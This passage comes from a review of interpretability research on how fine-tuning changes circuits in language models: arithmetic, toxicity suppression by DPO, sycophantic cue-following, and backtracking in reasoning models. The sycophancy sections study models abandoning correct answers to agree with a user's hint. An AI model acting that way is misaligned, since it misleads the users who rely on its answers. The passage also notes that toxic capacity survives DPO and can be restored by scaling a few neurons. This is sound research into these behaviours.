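The gap between nodes and edges also comes partly from how changes are counted. A head stays in the circuit until it loses its last edge, so a head that loses five of its 20 edges counts as five changed edges and no changed nodes. Even random reshuffling of edge scores would therefore probably change edges faster than nodes, and a factor of two or three should be compared with that baseline. The cut-off also adds edge changes, since an edge that moves from just outside the top 5% to just inside it counts as new and pushes another edge out.

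Some of the change may also be noise in the search, because circuit discovery is unstable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) extracted 330 circuits from one unchanged GPT-2 small, and only 7 edges appeared in more than 80% of them. Wang and colleagues tested one kind of stability by altering between 10% and 90% of the problems and searching again. The circuits of the base and tuned models kept more of their edges than those of a randomly initialised model. This suggests that the circuits reflect something the models learned, but it doesn't show how many edges would differ between two searches of the same checkpoint.

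For a rough comparison, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) applied the same method and 5% cut-off to anchoring, in which a number mentioned in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions shared many of their top edges, though the ranking changed. This overlap was only slightly smaller than that between the circuits for low and high anchors within one model, so at least on this task, fine-tuning changed the top edges about as much as a change of prompt did.

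### Giving more weights to the layers that change

If the changed edges matter, extra training capacity should be useful where they occur. Wang and colleagues tested this with a method called CircuitLoRA. They find the circuit before and after an ordinary round of fine-tuning, count the edge changes in each layer, and pick the five layers with the most. They then start over from the base model and fine-tune it with a larger LoRA correction in those five layers (rank 32, for example) than in the others (rank 8).

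CircuitLoRA beat standard LoRA of similar size by 2.46% on average. This matches the mean gain in percentage points across nine comparisons at the smaller setting, which cover five number ranges and four other tasks. CircuitLoRA scored 92.2% on sequences, compared with 83.4% for standard LoRA, but both scored 77.9% on sums up to 400. At the larger setting, the average gain across the same nine comparisons was about 1.2 points.

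The more useful control gave the larger corrections to five random layers. It scored 81.7% on sequences, about ten points below CircuitLoRA with the same number of trained weights, so the choice of layers made a difference. However, the critical layers also had their own learning rates, usually higher than the rest, which could account for part of CircuitLoRA's advantage over standard LoRA. Since the method needs the circuit of an already fine-tuned model, it is more useful as evidence about where training acts than as an efficient way to train.

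### Combining the circuits of two subtasks

Wang and colleagues also combined two tasks into one, with problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, which requires a subtraction and then a multiplication. The base model solved 0.9% of these problems. They merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the circuit for multiplication and division, and compared the result with the circuit they found for the two-step task.

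| Circuits compared | Shared among top 100 edges | Among top 500 | Among top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union and two-step circuit | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

The union resembles the two-step circuit more than the circuits of separate tasks resemble each other. It was also a passable substitute for the two-step circuit in choosing the critical layers. On two-step problems, CircuitLoRA reached 65.5% with the union, 67.2% with the two-step circuit, and 62.3% with random layers. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the circuit for a combined task is roughly the sum of its subtasks' circuits.

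The table also shows the limits of that reading, since two different tasks already share half of their top 100 edges, and the union misses more than half of the top 1,000 edges in the two-step circuit. Neither subtask requires the model to pass the result of a subtraction on to a multiplication, so the union is least likely to contain the part of the circuit that passes on the 16 in this example.

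### Recombination or construction

Recombination is the obvious explanation for a circuit with much the same nodes and different edges, but construction or amplification could also produce one. The nodes here are whole components, and one MLP block contains thousands of neurons. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a block a new function while the block stays in the circuit, and the comparison would count it as a preserved node. Amplification can change the edges because strengthening one existing path raises its edges in the ranking and pushes others below the cut-off.

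Wang and colleagues didn't test what any node does before and after fine-tuning, so the changed edges don't establish recombination. Prakash and colleagues did run such a test, using masking, which makes their claim about reuse more specific even though they studied an easier task. Two studies from 2026 directly examine the quantities a model computes when it does arithmetic.

### Numbers as points on circles

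In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Earlier work had found that the model answers by ordinary addition, treating June as 6, adding 4, and converting 10 into October. It represents these numbers partly as positions on circles.

A circle with period T places the number n at an angle of 360° × n/T, so that numbers T apart land on the same point. The two-dimensional plane in which the activations trace out such a circle is a Fourier plane. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. Take the question of which month comes nine months after August:

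- On the circle with period 10, August (8) is at 288° and the offset (9) at 324°. The angles add up to 612°, which is the same as 252°, the position of 7. This gives the last digit of the sum.
- On the circle with period 20, the angles are 144° and 162°. They add up to 306°, the position of 17, which separates 17 from 7.

The model still has to convert 17 into a month by subtracting 12, which gives 5, or May.

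The base model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but it scored only 36.3% over all 1,074 questions, whose sums went up to 96. Todd and colleagues trained a rank-8 LoRA correction in just the layer 3 MLP block, on sums up to 24, and accuracy rose to 71.9%. No other weights changed, so the later layers must already have been able to add these numbers and convert the result into a month when given better input. Corrections placed after about layer 14 hardly helped.

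Inside the model, the circles became sharper. Todd and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the activations an ideal circle explains, on a scale up to 1. For the sum, this rose by 0.23 on average at layer 18 for periods that suit decimal numbers (2, 5, 10, 20 and 50), and by about 0.04 for other periods. That looks like amplification of a representation the base model already had. (At layer 22, circles with periods of 14, 25 and 33 also sharpened, and the base model had these only weakly, if at all.)

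Todd and colleagues then tried to sharpen the circles directly by training a second correction without correct answers. Its only objective was to move the layer 18 activations for the month and the offset towards ideal positions on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. It scored 73.3%. The scores for both corrections come from the best of many configurations. When they chose the configuration on a separate range of sums, each kind averaged 62.8%, so the two methods work about equally well, but less well than their best scores suggest.

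Amplification doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, copying the fine-tuned model's sharper circles into the base model should fix its answers. Todd and colleagues tried this by replacing the base model's coordinates in those Fourier planes with the fine-tuned model's coordinates on the same question. Accuracy went from 36.3% to 37.3%, and replacing coordinates along a random set of directions did no better.

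They then computed the directions along which the two models' activations differed most at layer 18. Patching the top 16, out of 4,096 dimensions, raised the base model to 65.5% with activations from the first correction and 68.9% with activations from the second, which is 82% and 88% of the gain. The small number of directions makes this result informative. Patching all 4,096 would be expected to recover most of the gain, because the layers after 18 are identical in both models.

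These directions mainly encode the sum. When Todd and colleagues replaced the patched values with their average over all questions with the same sum, the base model still reached 62.9% and 60.5%. Averages over questions with the same offset gave 38.5% and 22.2%, even though the offset explained more of the variance in the activations than the sum.

The failed patch supports a narrower conclusion than it first appears to. Todd and colleagues copied the planes for the two numbers being added, but the gain was in the sum, which the model computes at around the same layer, so the cleaner operands may arrive too late to make a difference there. The result shows that a representation can become visibly sharper during fine-tuning without accounting for the improvement at the point where the researchers measured it, so a study that looked only at the sharper circles would have credited them wrongly.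 It doesn't show that the fine-tuned model stopped using the circles.

The model did not learn the general rule either. The first correction reached 100% accuracy on the range of sums it was trained on but 58.6% on sums from 49 to 96.

### The search for a carry variable

Longer sums need a further quantity. In 48 + 39, the units column gives 8 + 9 = 17, so the digit is 7 and the carry is 1. The tens column gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 87. For digits a and b and incoming carry c, each column computes

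r = a + b + c

digit = r mod 10

next carry = ⌊r/10⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A model that lost the carry would answer 77. If fine-tuning built a new adding mechanism, a stored carry is one of the first things to look for.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for carry information in two checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one taken after supervised fine-tuning and the final one, which had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning. Linear probes at the last token of the question predicted the incoming carry with 71.1% accuracy in the supervised checkpoint and 73.8% in the final one, compared with 57.3% for always giving the more common answer. So some carry information is readable in both checkpoints, and later training hardly changed how readable it is.

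Dalton then tried to change the carry inside the model. A successful intervention on 48 + 39 would turn the tens carry from 1 to 0 and the answer from 87 to 77, with the 7 left alone. He tried three methods:

- Pushing activations along the direction the probe had found moved the model towards the altered answer no more than pushing along random directions did.
- A trained search for a part of the activation to swap between two problems selected about half of its 4,096 dimensions. Swapping this part produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test pairs for the supervised checkpoint and 12.5% for the final one.
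- Patching the eight tokens before the relevant column, at layer 27, never produced the complete predicted answer.

The gap between 1.6% and 12.5% is seven pairs, and neither figure is high enough to count as control over the carry. Patching activations from one checkpoint into the other had much the same effect as patching within a single checkpoint, so there was no sign that later training had changed how the model encodes a carry.

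This is weak evidence against construction, because all three methods could miss a carry that is spread over many tokens or layers, or stored in a nonlinear form. Dalton also started from the supervised checkpoint, which had already seen a lot of mathematics, so his experiments can't show whether supervised fine-tuning built a carry mechanism that the base model lacked. The clearest difference he found was in how the models wrote out their working, which is a reasoning behaviour. On 100 sums, the supervised checkpoint answered 96% correctly when it continued from the final checkpoint's working and 89% when it continued from its own.

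## Toxicity and cue-following in chat models

Developers also fine-tune language models to change how they respond to people, for example to make them polite or to stop them from explaining how to hurt someone. This alignment training usually begins with supervised examples and continues with preference training or reinforcement learning. Researchers have closely studied its effect on abusive language, which developers want to suppress. They have also studied models' tendency to drop a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one, which many people attribute to alignment training itself.

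### Toxic vectors that stay in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, reduced abusive output in GPT-2 medium with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no second model to grade the texts. The preferred texts were GPT-2's normal continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and the rejected texts were continuations it wrote while the researchers pushed its activations towards abuse. On 1,199 prompts that provoke abuse, an automated scorer rated the model's continuations 0.453 for toxicity before training and 0.208 afterwards.

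The abuse came partly from particular MLP neurons. An MLP block adds this sum to the residual stream x:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

The function σ computes neuron i's activation mᵢ from the match between the stream and the neuron's input weights kᵢ. The neuron adds its output vector vᵢ, scaled by mᵢ, to the stream. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments and looked for output vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these vectors raise the scores of swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the stream at the last layer cut toxicity to 0.305.

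DPO hardly changed these vectors. All the weights in the tuned model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic neurons fired less because the residual stream reaching them now carried a small extra vector, an offset, which moved it out of the region where those neurons respond.

The offset came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers, most of them inactive on these prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron still has a slightly negative activation. If that activation is −0.1 and training changes the neuron's output vector by d, the neuron's contribution to the stream changes by −0.1 × d. Thousands of these changes point in roughly the same direction, so they add up to the offset.

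DPO therefore left the ability to produce abuse in place and routed activity around it. Jain and colleagues found something similar in their counting models, but their wrapper sits in a few components that a researcher can prune, while the DPO offset is spread over many layers. Lee and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the loss explains the difference, because preference training penalises departures from the original model and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't.

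Multiplying the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten made the model as toxic as it was before DPO. This shows that the neurons can still produce abuse, but not that DPO had reduced the abuse by making them less active.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested that explanation in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They took each model before DPO and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO reduced toxicity mainly by lowering these activations, this change should have reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did.

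| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | All neurons that moved away from toxicity patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the drop in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral and about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The rest came from small shifts throughout the MLP blocks. In each model, between 52% and 58% of all neurons wrote less along the toxic direction, and the others wrote more. Activity tended to fall in neurons that write towards toxicity and rise in neurons that write away from it.

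Patching every neuron that had moved away from toxicity matched or beat DPO (last column). That is partly built into the test, because Yang and colleagues selected only neurons that had moved in that direction. The group is also very large, at about 239,000 neurons in Llama.

In a stricter test that used nothing from the DPO model, Yang and colleagues raised or lowered the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, depending on how each neuron lined up with the toxicity probe. Llama's toxicity fell to 0.241, the same as with DPO, although its continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less well. Slight changes to existing neurons can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does if they are spread across enough neurons.

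Both studies conclude that the pretrained ability survives DPO, but they disagree about how much of DPO's effect acts through the neurons that write abuse most directly. The newer account also treats toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, most output vectors were toxic along one direction and the opposite along another, and the neurons no longer fell into coherent groups.

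### Following the prompt instead of memory

Preference training can also strengthen something a model already does. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, gave models prompts that contradicted facts they had memorised and checked which version the models repeated. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with nine recipes. DPO raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 59% to 96% on data like its training data. Supervised training on conflicting examples helped moderately. Five reinforcement learning recipes hardly helped, but only one directly rewarded following the prompt.

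Gupta and Gupta then ablated each of the 336 attention heads in turn, in the starting model and in six trained versions. Each trained version kept seven or eight of the starting model's eight most important heads, whereas a task that required recall from memory shared none of them.

Before any training, they also computed the average difference between the model's activations when it followed the prompt and when it followed its memory. Adding this direction to the starting model reproduced only 35% of DPO's gain. Subtracting it from the trained models removed their gains, but it also weakened the preference the model had before training: the version trained on conflicting examples fell to 27%, below the starting model's 47%. The starting model had already gone through instruction tuning, so this study can't show that the heads date from pretraining.

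### One circuit for four kinds of hint

A chat model that answers a question correctly may switch to a wrong answer if the user adds "I think the answer is B". This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. A common explanation is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, and that models learn this from the ratings. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this explanation in *Many Biases, One Circuit* by tracing the attention heads behind the switch through successive stages of training.

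They used multiple-choice questions, with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong option. There were four kinds of cue:

- the user suggests an answer;
- the prompt contains a fake earlier answer from the model;
- the prompt mentions an irrelevant fact about the wrong option;
- an example earlier in the prompt gives the same question with the wrong label.

A model *caves* on a question if it answers correctly without the cue but picks the cued option with it. Aligned models caved on 4% to 98% of the questions they could answer, depending on the model and the cue.

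To find the responsible heads, Gupta and colleagues patched each head's output at the last token with its output on the same question without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many wrong answers this corrected, then patched the top eight together on other questions. This reversed 92% of the caving in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The Llama figure is slightly inflated because a fifth of its test cases were also used to select the heads. In the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the top eight reversed only 44%.

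The best evidence for a shared circuit comes from a test that Gupta and colleagues ran on two models. Heads chosen using three kinds of cue still reversed 60% to 98% of the caving on a fourth kind, which was not used to choose them.

Gupta and colleagues call some of the heads readers because they attend mostly to the letter of the cued option. Other heads, the writers, attend elsewhere but reverse many wrong answers when patched. The path from readers to writers was tested only in Gemma-2-2B. Patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 wrong answers, but only 1 when the writers were held fixed. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10, but only 3 with the writers fixed, so the writers also pass on signals from other heads.

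### Base models cave too

Giving these heads back their old weights did not weaken cue-following, though it should have if alignment had built the behaviour into them. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning. The model still picked the cued option 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 80% before. To check that copying weights can change behaviour at all, they copied the tuned model's first 12 layers into the base model, which raised its rate from 21% to 90%.

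The six heads in the modified model still received their input from tuned layers. The test therefore shows that the base model's versions of the heads can do this job when the rest of the network supplies the right signals, but not that the base model supplies those signals.

Comparing base and aligned models directly is harder than it looks. Aligned models expect chat format, in which special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Four of the six base models answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly in that format, so there were few questions on which they could cave. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tested both versions in plain text, each time on questions that both could answer:

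| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: aligned | Chat format: base | Chat format: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

Four of the models appear to cave more after alignment in the chat format, but three of them caved less in plain text. The fourth, OLMo-2, also caved more in plain text, but that increase is no longer statistically significant when the researchers score the text it writes instead of the probabilities of the answer letters. The plain-text results are more reliable because the chat comparisons rest on only 31 to 51 questions each, and they are good evidence that cue-following comes from pretraining.

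### Switching it on in chat format

A small amount of fine-tuning is enough to make a base model follow cues in chat format. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model with LoRA for 50 steps on 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. They tested it on questions where Meta's chat version had given in to the cue, and counted every answer that matched the cue, including those on questions the model couldn't answer unaided. In three runs with different examples, the model picked the cued option 86% to 94% of the time. The Tulu version, fine-tuned on 939,000 examples, did so 80% of the time.

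Patching the eight heads found in Meta's chat model undid 54% to 73% of the caving in these lightly tuned models. Fine-tuning on even 200 examples of code raised the caving rate to between 81% and 91%, though the same heads then accounted for less of the caving (37% to 58%).

A simpler description is that the examples taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions in chat format, and cue-following came with that. On similar questions without a cue, the base model was right only about 3% of the time in that format, compared with about half the time after fine-tuning on 200 examples. On this reading, fine-tuning made a general ability available in a new format, and the cue circuit was part of that ability.

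Examples in the prompt produced part of the same effect without any training. Eight generic exchanges between a user and an assistant raised the base model's rate of picking the cued option from 22% to 69%. Patching three readers and three writers undid about half of the resulting caving, and patching the writers alone undid almost as much. The effect disappeared when the researchers rewrote the same exchanges as questions and answers without the chat roles. Of the 41 questions the model could answer under both conditions, it caved on 19 with the roles and none without them. This comparison wasn't planned in advance, and the effect was weaker in Gemma-2-2B.

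Adding a single direction to the base model was also enough to make it follow cues. Gupta and colleagues averaged the difference between the tuned and base models' layer 12 activations on multiple-choice prompts without cues, then added the result to the base model at the last token. The base model then picked the cued option 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the tuned model and 18% for the base model with a random direction. Without a cue, however, it answered only 40% of questions correctly, compared with 79% for the tuned model. With a direction computed from ordinary, non-multiple-choice prompts, the base model picked the cued option only 28% of the time. This fits the simpler description, because the effective direction seems to carry information about answering multiple-choice questions.

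Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, describe how a model might choose among circuits it already has. They studied base and tuned versions of OLMo-2 on simple instructions, such as to give the opposite of an adjective. By the last token of the instruction, the model has formed a vector that identifies the task. Patching this vector into a prompt without the instruction helped the model towards the right answer, especially when they patched several layers at once.

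A probe could tell the tasks apart with over 98% accuracy in the base model as well. In the 1-billion-parameter versions, mostly the same heads were active across tasks in early layers, but different heads were active in later layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the vector selects the later circuit and gains this role only through instruction tuning. Their evidence that the vector selects the circuit is correlational, because they traced each head's strongest attention links without intervening on the model. Patching a base model's vector into the tuned model would test this role more directly.

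### From preference training to reinforcement learning

Gupta and colleagues used released checkpoints of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 to compare each model after DPO with the same model after the last training stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured susceptibility, the number of points by which a cue raises the probability of the wrong option.

Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the rises were significant after correction for multiple testing. They ranged from 0.9 to 11.6 points. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, whose weights had moved 1/45 as much in this stage as the 8-billion model's. The training recipe also matters, since Meta's chat model, which starts from the same base as Tulu-3-8B, was about 15 points less susceptible than Tulu's final version.

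To find what had changed, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the two stages. They ran one model with the attention weights that the other computed on the same prompt, but only in the six layers just below the first reader. Everything else stayed as it was. They measured the share of the difference that the swap moved as

M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_other − S_own)

where S is susceptibility. Suppose a cue adds 20 points in the DPO model and 30 in its successor. If the DPO model reaches 26 with the borrowed attention, M is 0.6.

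For suggested answers, M was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions in Tulu-3-8B, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo-2-7B. Both models still answered questions without a cue correctly. Most of the change in this stage therefore lies in which tokens these middle layers attend to. In OLMo, swapping only the queries transferred over half of the difference, while in Tulu the effect was spread more evenly over queries, keys and values.

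Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that the six layers must move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set. The six layers failed this test in Tulu because some of the random control sets included layer 17, which holds the main writer, and moved 63% to 74% of the difference. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model that excluded all the circuit's layers, and none moved as much as 30%. This isn't an independent confirmation, because they had noticed layer 17's role on the same questions. The swaps used only 57 and 54 questions, and the paper lists thirteen preset rules that its results didn't meet.

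Amplification fits this stage best. In the Llama base model, scaling the same layers' attention to the cue from zero to four times its normal strength steadily raised susceptibility from 5 to 23 points. The layers already had this influence before any alignment training, and reinforcement learning seems to have increased its use. The readers explain less, since scaling only their attention to the cue accounted for none of the difference in Tulu and a little over a third in OLMo.

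### Outside multiple choice

When models answered trivia questions in their own words, the circuit mattered much less. Patching it reversed 16% of the caving in Gemma-2-2B, compared with at most 7% for random heads. In Llama it reversed 4 of 56 cases, one more than the best random set. Gupta and colleagues note that the circuit's heads may overlap with heads that choose among answer letters. The circuit mattered more in conversations where the user challenged a correct answer, where patching it reversed 75% of the retractions in Gemma and 44% in Llama.

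Other evidence suggests that such heads respond to more than letters. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared users who named an option's letter with users who described the answer. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same in both settings, and they scored low on tests for heads that copy earlier text.

The circuit also helps when the user is right. In Gemma-2-2B, Gupta and colleagues cut attention to the cue to a tenth of its strength. This removed 75% of the increase in caving from a wrong suggestion and 76% of the accuracy gain from a correct one.

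## Backtracking and newly active attention heads in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers make one from an ordinary language model either by reinforcement learning, usually on problems whose answers a program can check, or by distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought that a stronger reasoning model wrote. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller ones, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which started as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

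*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five distilled R1 models with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The distilled models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per answer, against 14.4 for the ordinary models. They also devoted a larger share of their sentences to expressing uncertainty, testing examples and backtracking, in which a model abandons its current approach and tries another. Both groups devoted similar shares to setting up the problem and to deduction. Since ordinary models rarely backtrack, backtracking is a good test of whether a new behaviour requires new mechanisms.

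### A backtracking direction in the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B. They used steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it writes. They computed the vector from the base model:

1. The distilled model wrote chains of thought for 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked.
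2. The researchers ran these texts through the base model and saved its residual stream at layer 10 of 32. They used the tokens from 13 to 8 places before each backtracking event, usually the start of the previous sentence.
3. They averaged these activations and subtracted the average over all the texts.
4. They added the resulting vector, at various strengths, to the layer 10 activations of either model as it wrote.

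Activations from before backtracking begins should capture what leads to it, and vectors from this earlier window steered better than vectors from the backtracking itself.

The base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as much as a vector computed the same way from the distilled model's own activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, while two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

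### Is it only the word "wait"?

The base model's layer 10 vector must induce backtracking through what later layers compute from it, rather than by directly raising the score of "Wait", the word with which reasoning models often begin a reversal. Ward and colleagues multiplied the vector by the model's output matrix, which gives the score it would add to each token if it reached the output unchanged. The vector did not noticeably raise the scores of tokens containing "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at inducing backtracking.

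They also tried five other interventions: adding the average activation, adding random noise, scaling up the existing activations, and adding vectors computed from sentences of deduction or problem set-up. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of these. But noise also made the distilled model write "wait" more often while its text stayed coherent, so some of the steering effect may come from disturbing a model that already tends to backtrack.

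Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", which is cruder than these controls. Of the sentences this method flagged, GPT-4o classed 63% as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the strongest steering they checked. When the researchers read the sentences themselves, they classed about 83% as backtracking.

A model can also write "wait" without changing its answer. The distilled Llama model had already found three primes that add up to 100 (2, 19 and 79) when it wrote "Wait, but just to make sure there are no other combinations". *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates uses of "wait" that come before the model settles on its answer from later ones, which mostly re-check or restate it. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in three reasoning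 models with 32 billion parameters, 84% to 89% of the chains of thought contained only one distinct answer, although the models proposed an answer six to ten times on average. The vector may therefore control the model's tendency to check its answer more than its ability to find a better approach.

### An old representation with a new effect

This is the clearest example of recombination in the literature on fine-tuning. Both models contain the direction, but only the distilled model turns it into backtracking. Even strong steering did not make the base model backtrack at all, so fine-tuning did more than amplify an existing backtracking mechanism. But it did not build the whole mechanism, since activations from the base model could be used to steer the distilled one.

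The experiment identifies the direction but not the components that respond to it. Fine-tuning must have changed how the distilled model uses the direction. It may have led existing components to read it, or built new ones that do. Patching later components between the base and distilled models could help distinguish these possibilities. The conclusion that the base model doesn't backtrack also depends on a word count, which would miss doubt expressed in other words.

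In unsteered text, the direction was present much of the time, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals that work together, and they describe their result as an existence proof from a single pair of models.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found evidence of both old and new signals in the same pair of models. They trained a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for both models and how strongly each model uses each feature. Of its 32,768 features, they kept the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. Both groups contained many features shared by the two models and some found only in the distilled model. More of these new features lowered the probability of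 "wait" than raised it, so distillation may also have taught the model when to stop reconsidering. Troitskii and colleagues warn that this way of sorting features is imperfect.

Ward and colleagues conjecture that the direction represents something more abstract than backtracking. Confidence is a plausible candidate. Cheng and colleagues asked their models to rate their confidence after each proposed answer, then computed a vector by subtracting the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings. In one model, Olmo 3 32B, adding this vector lowered the probability that a word such as "Wait" came next by 22 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36 points. A vector computed from the difference between final and earlier answers steered backtracking about as well but hardly changed the stated confidence. A base model could well represent doubt in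 a text without acting on it. But Cheng and colleagues tested only reasoning models, so nobody has shown that their direction is the same as the one in Llama.

### Attention heads missing from the base circuit

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, argue that reasoning training makes new, specialised attention heads emerge. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already tuned for mathematics and instructions, with an R1-distilled version and versions they trained themselves. They found circuits with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method that Wang and colleagues applied to arithmetic. They call a head emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's.

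On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the starting model's circuit had 56 attention heads. Distillation added 32 heads, supervised fine-tuning added 34, and reinforcement learning added 19 or 20, depending on the training data. About two thirds of the original heads and all of the original MLP blocks stayed in the circuit after distillation.

To test whether the emergent heads matter, Park and colleagues set the outputs of about five to ten of them to zero. For comparison, they did the same with heads found only in the starting model's circuit. These are the distilled models' scores (in %) on two years of the AIME, on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and on an easier mathematics competition (AMC):

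| Distilled model | Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Only in the starting circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Only in the starting circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

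In the smaller model, removing emergent heads lowered every score. But removing the heads that had supposedly dropped out of the circuit lowered the GPQA and AMC scores more. In the larger model, removing emergent heads improved three of the four scores. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the fall from 30.0% to 26.6% is a difference of one problem.

Setting a head to zero can also cause general damage. In a pilot test, Park and colleagues instead replaced heads' outputs with averages. The AMC score fell from about 60% to about 50% whether they did this to emergent heads or to other heads, so this milder method hardly distinguished the two.

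### New heads or unused ones

A head can be absent from the base circuit because it does nothing useful in the base model, or because the search used text that didn't activate it. Park and colleagues searched the two models on different text. For the base model, the clean input contained its own style of answer ("To determine the molecular ...") and the corrupted input contained the reasoning model's ("Okay, so I have this problem ..."). For the reasoning model, they swapped the two. A head that helps any model continue informal thinking aloud could therefore count as emergent even if fine-tuning never changed it.

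*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that the first few tokens largely determine whether a distilled R1 model reasons straight through or backtracks.

Park and colleagues' own experiments show that a circuit can gain heads without further training. A marker in the prompt controls whether Qwen3-8B answers with a chain of thought. Its circuit contained many more heads with the chain of thought off than with it on, although the weights were identical.

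Some emergent heads also affect the starting model. Park and colleagues identified heads that emerged during reinforcement learning on grade-school problems, then rescaled the same heads in the model from before that training. Strengthening them by 30% raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 56.0% to 60.2%, and halving their strength raised it to 63.0%. Both changes cut the AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3%. The heads were evidently active before training, but their function is hard to identify because strengthening and weakening them had similar effects.

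Zeroing the heads that emerged under supervised training reduced the AIME, AMC and MATH scores to almost zero. The paper's table lists these results under the starting model, and the scores without ablation match that model's. If the label is right, the starting model already depended on heads that were missing from the circuit identified for it. The evidence therefore supports calling these heads "newly important on this text" better than it supports calling them "new". Running both models on the same text, then patching the heads from one into the other, would better test whether their function changed.

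### Heads that accumulate and heads that come and go

Park and colleagues extracted a circuit every 100 training steps. Under supervised training, about half of the emergent heads had appeared by step 100, and most stayed until the end. Under reinforcement learning, heads instead entered and left the circuit throughout training, and their number rose and fell with the reward.

The reinforcement method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), suggests why. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, here 16, and each answer gets an advantage of

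A = (R − mean(R)) / std(R)

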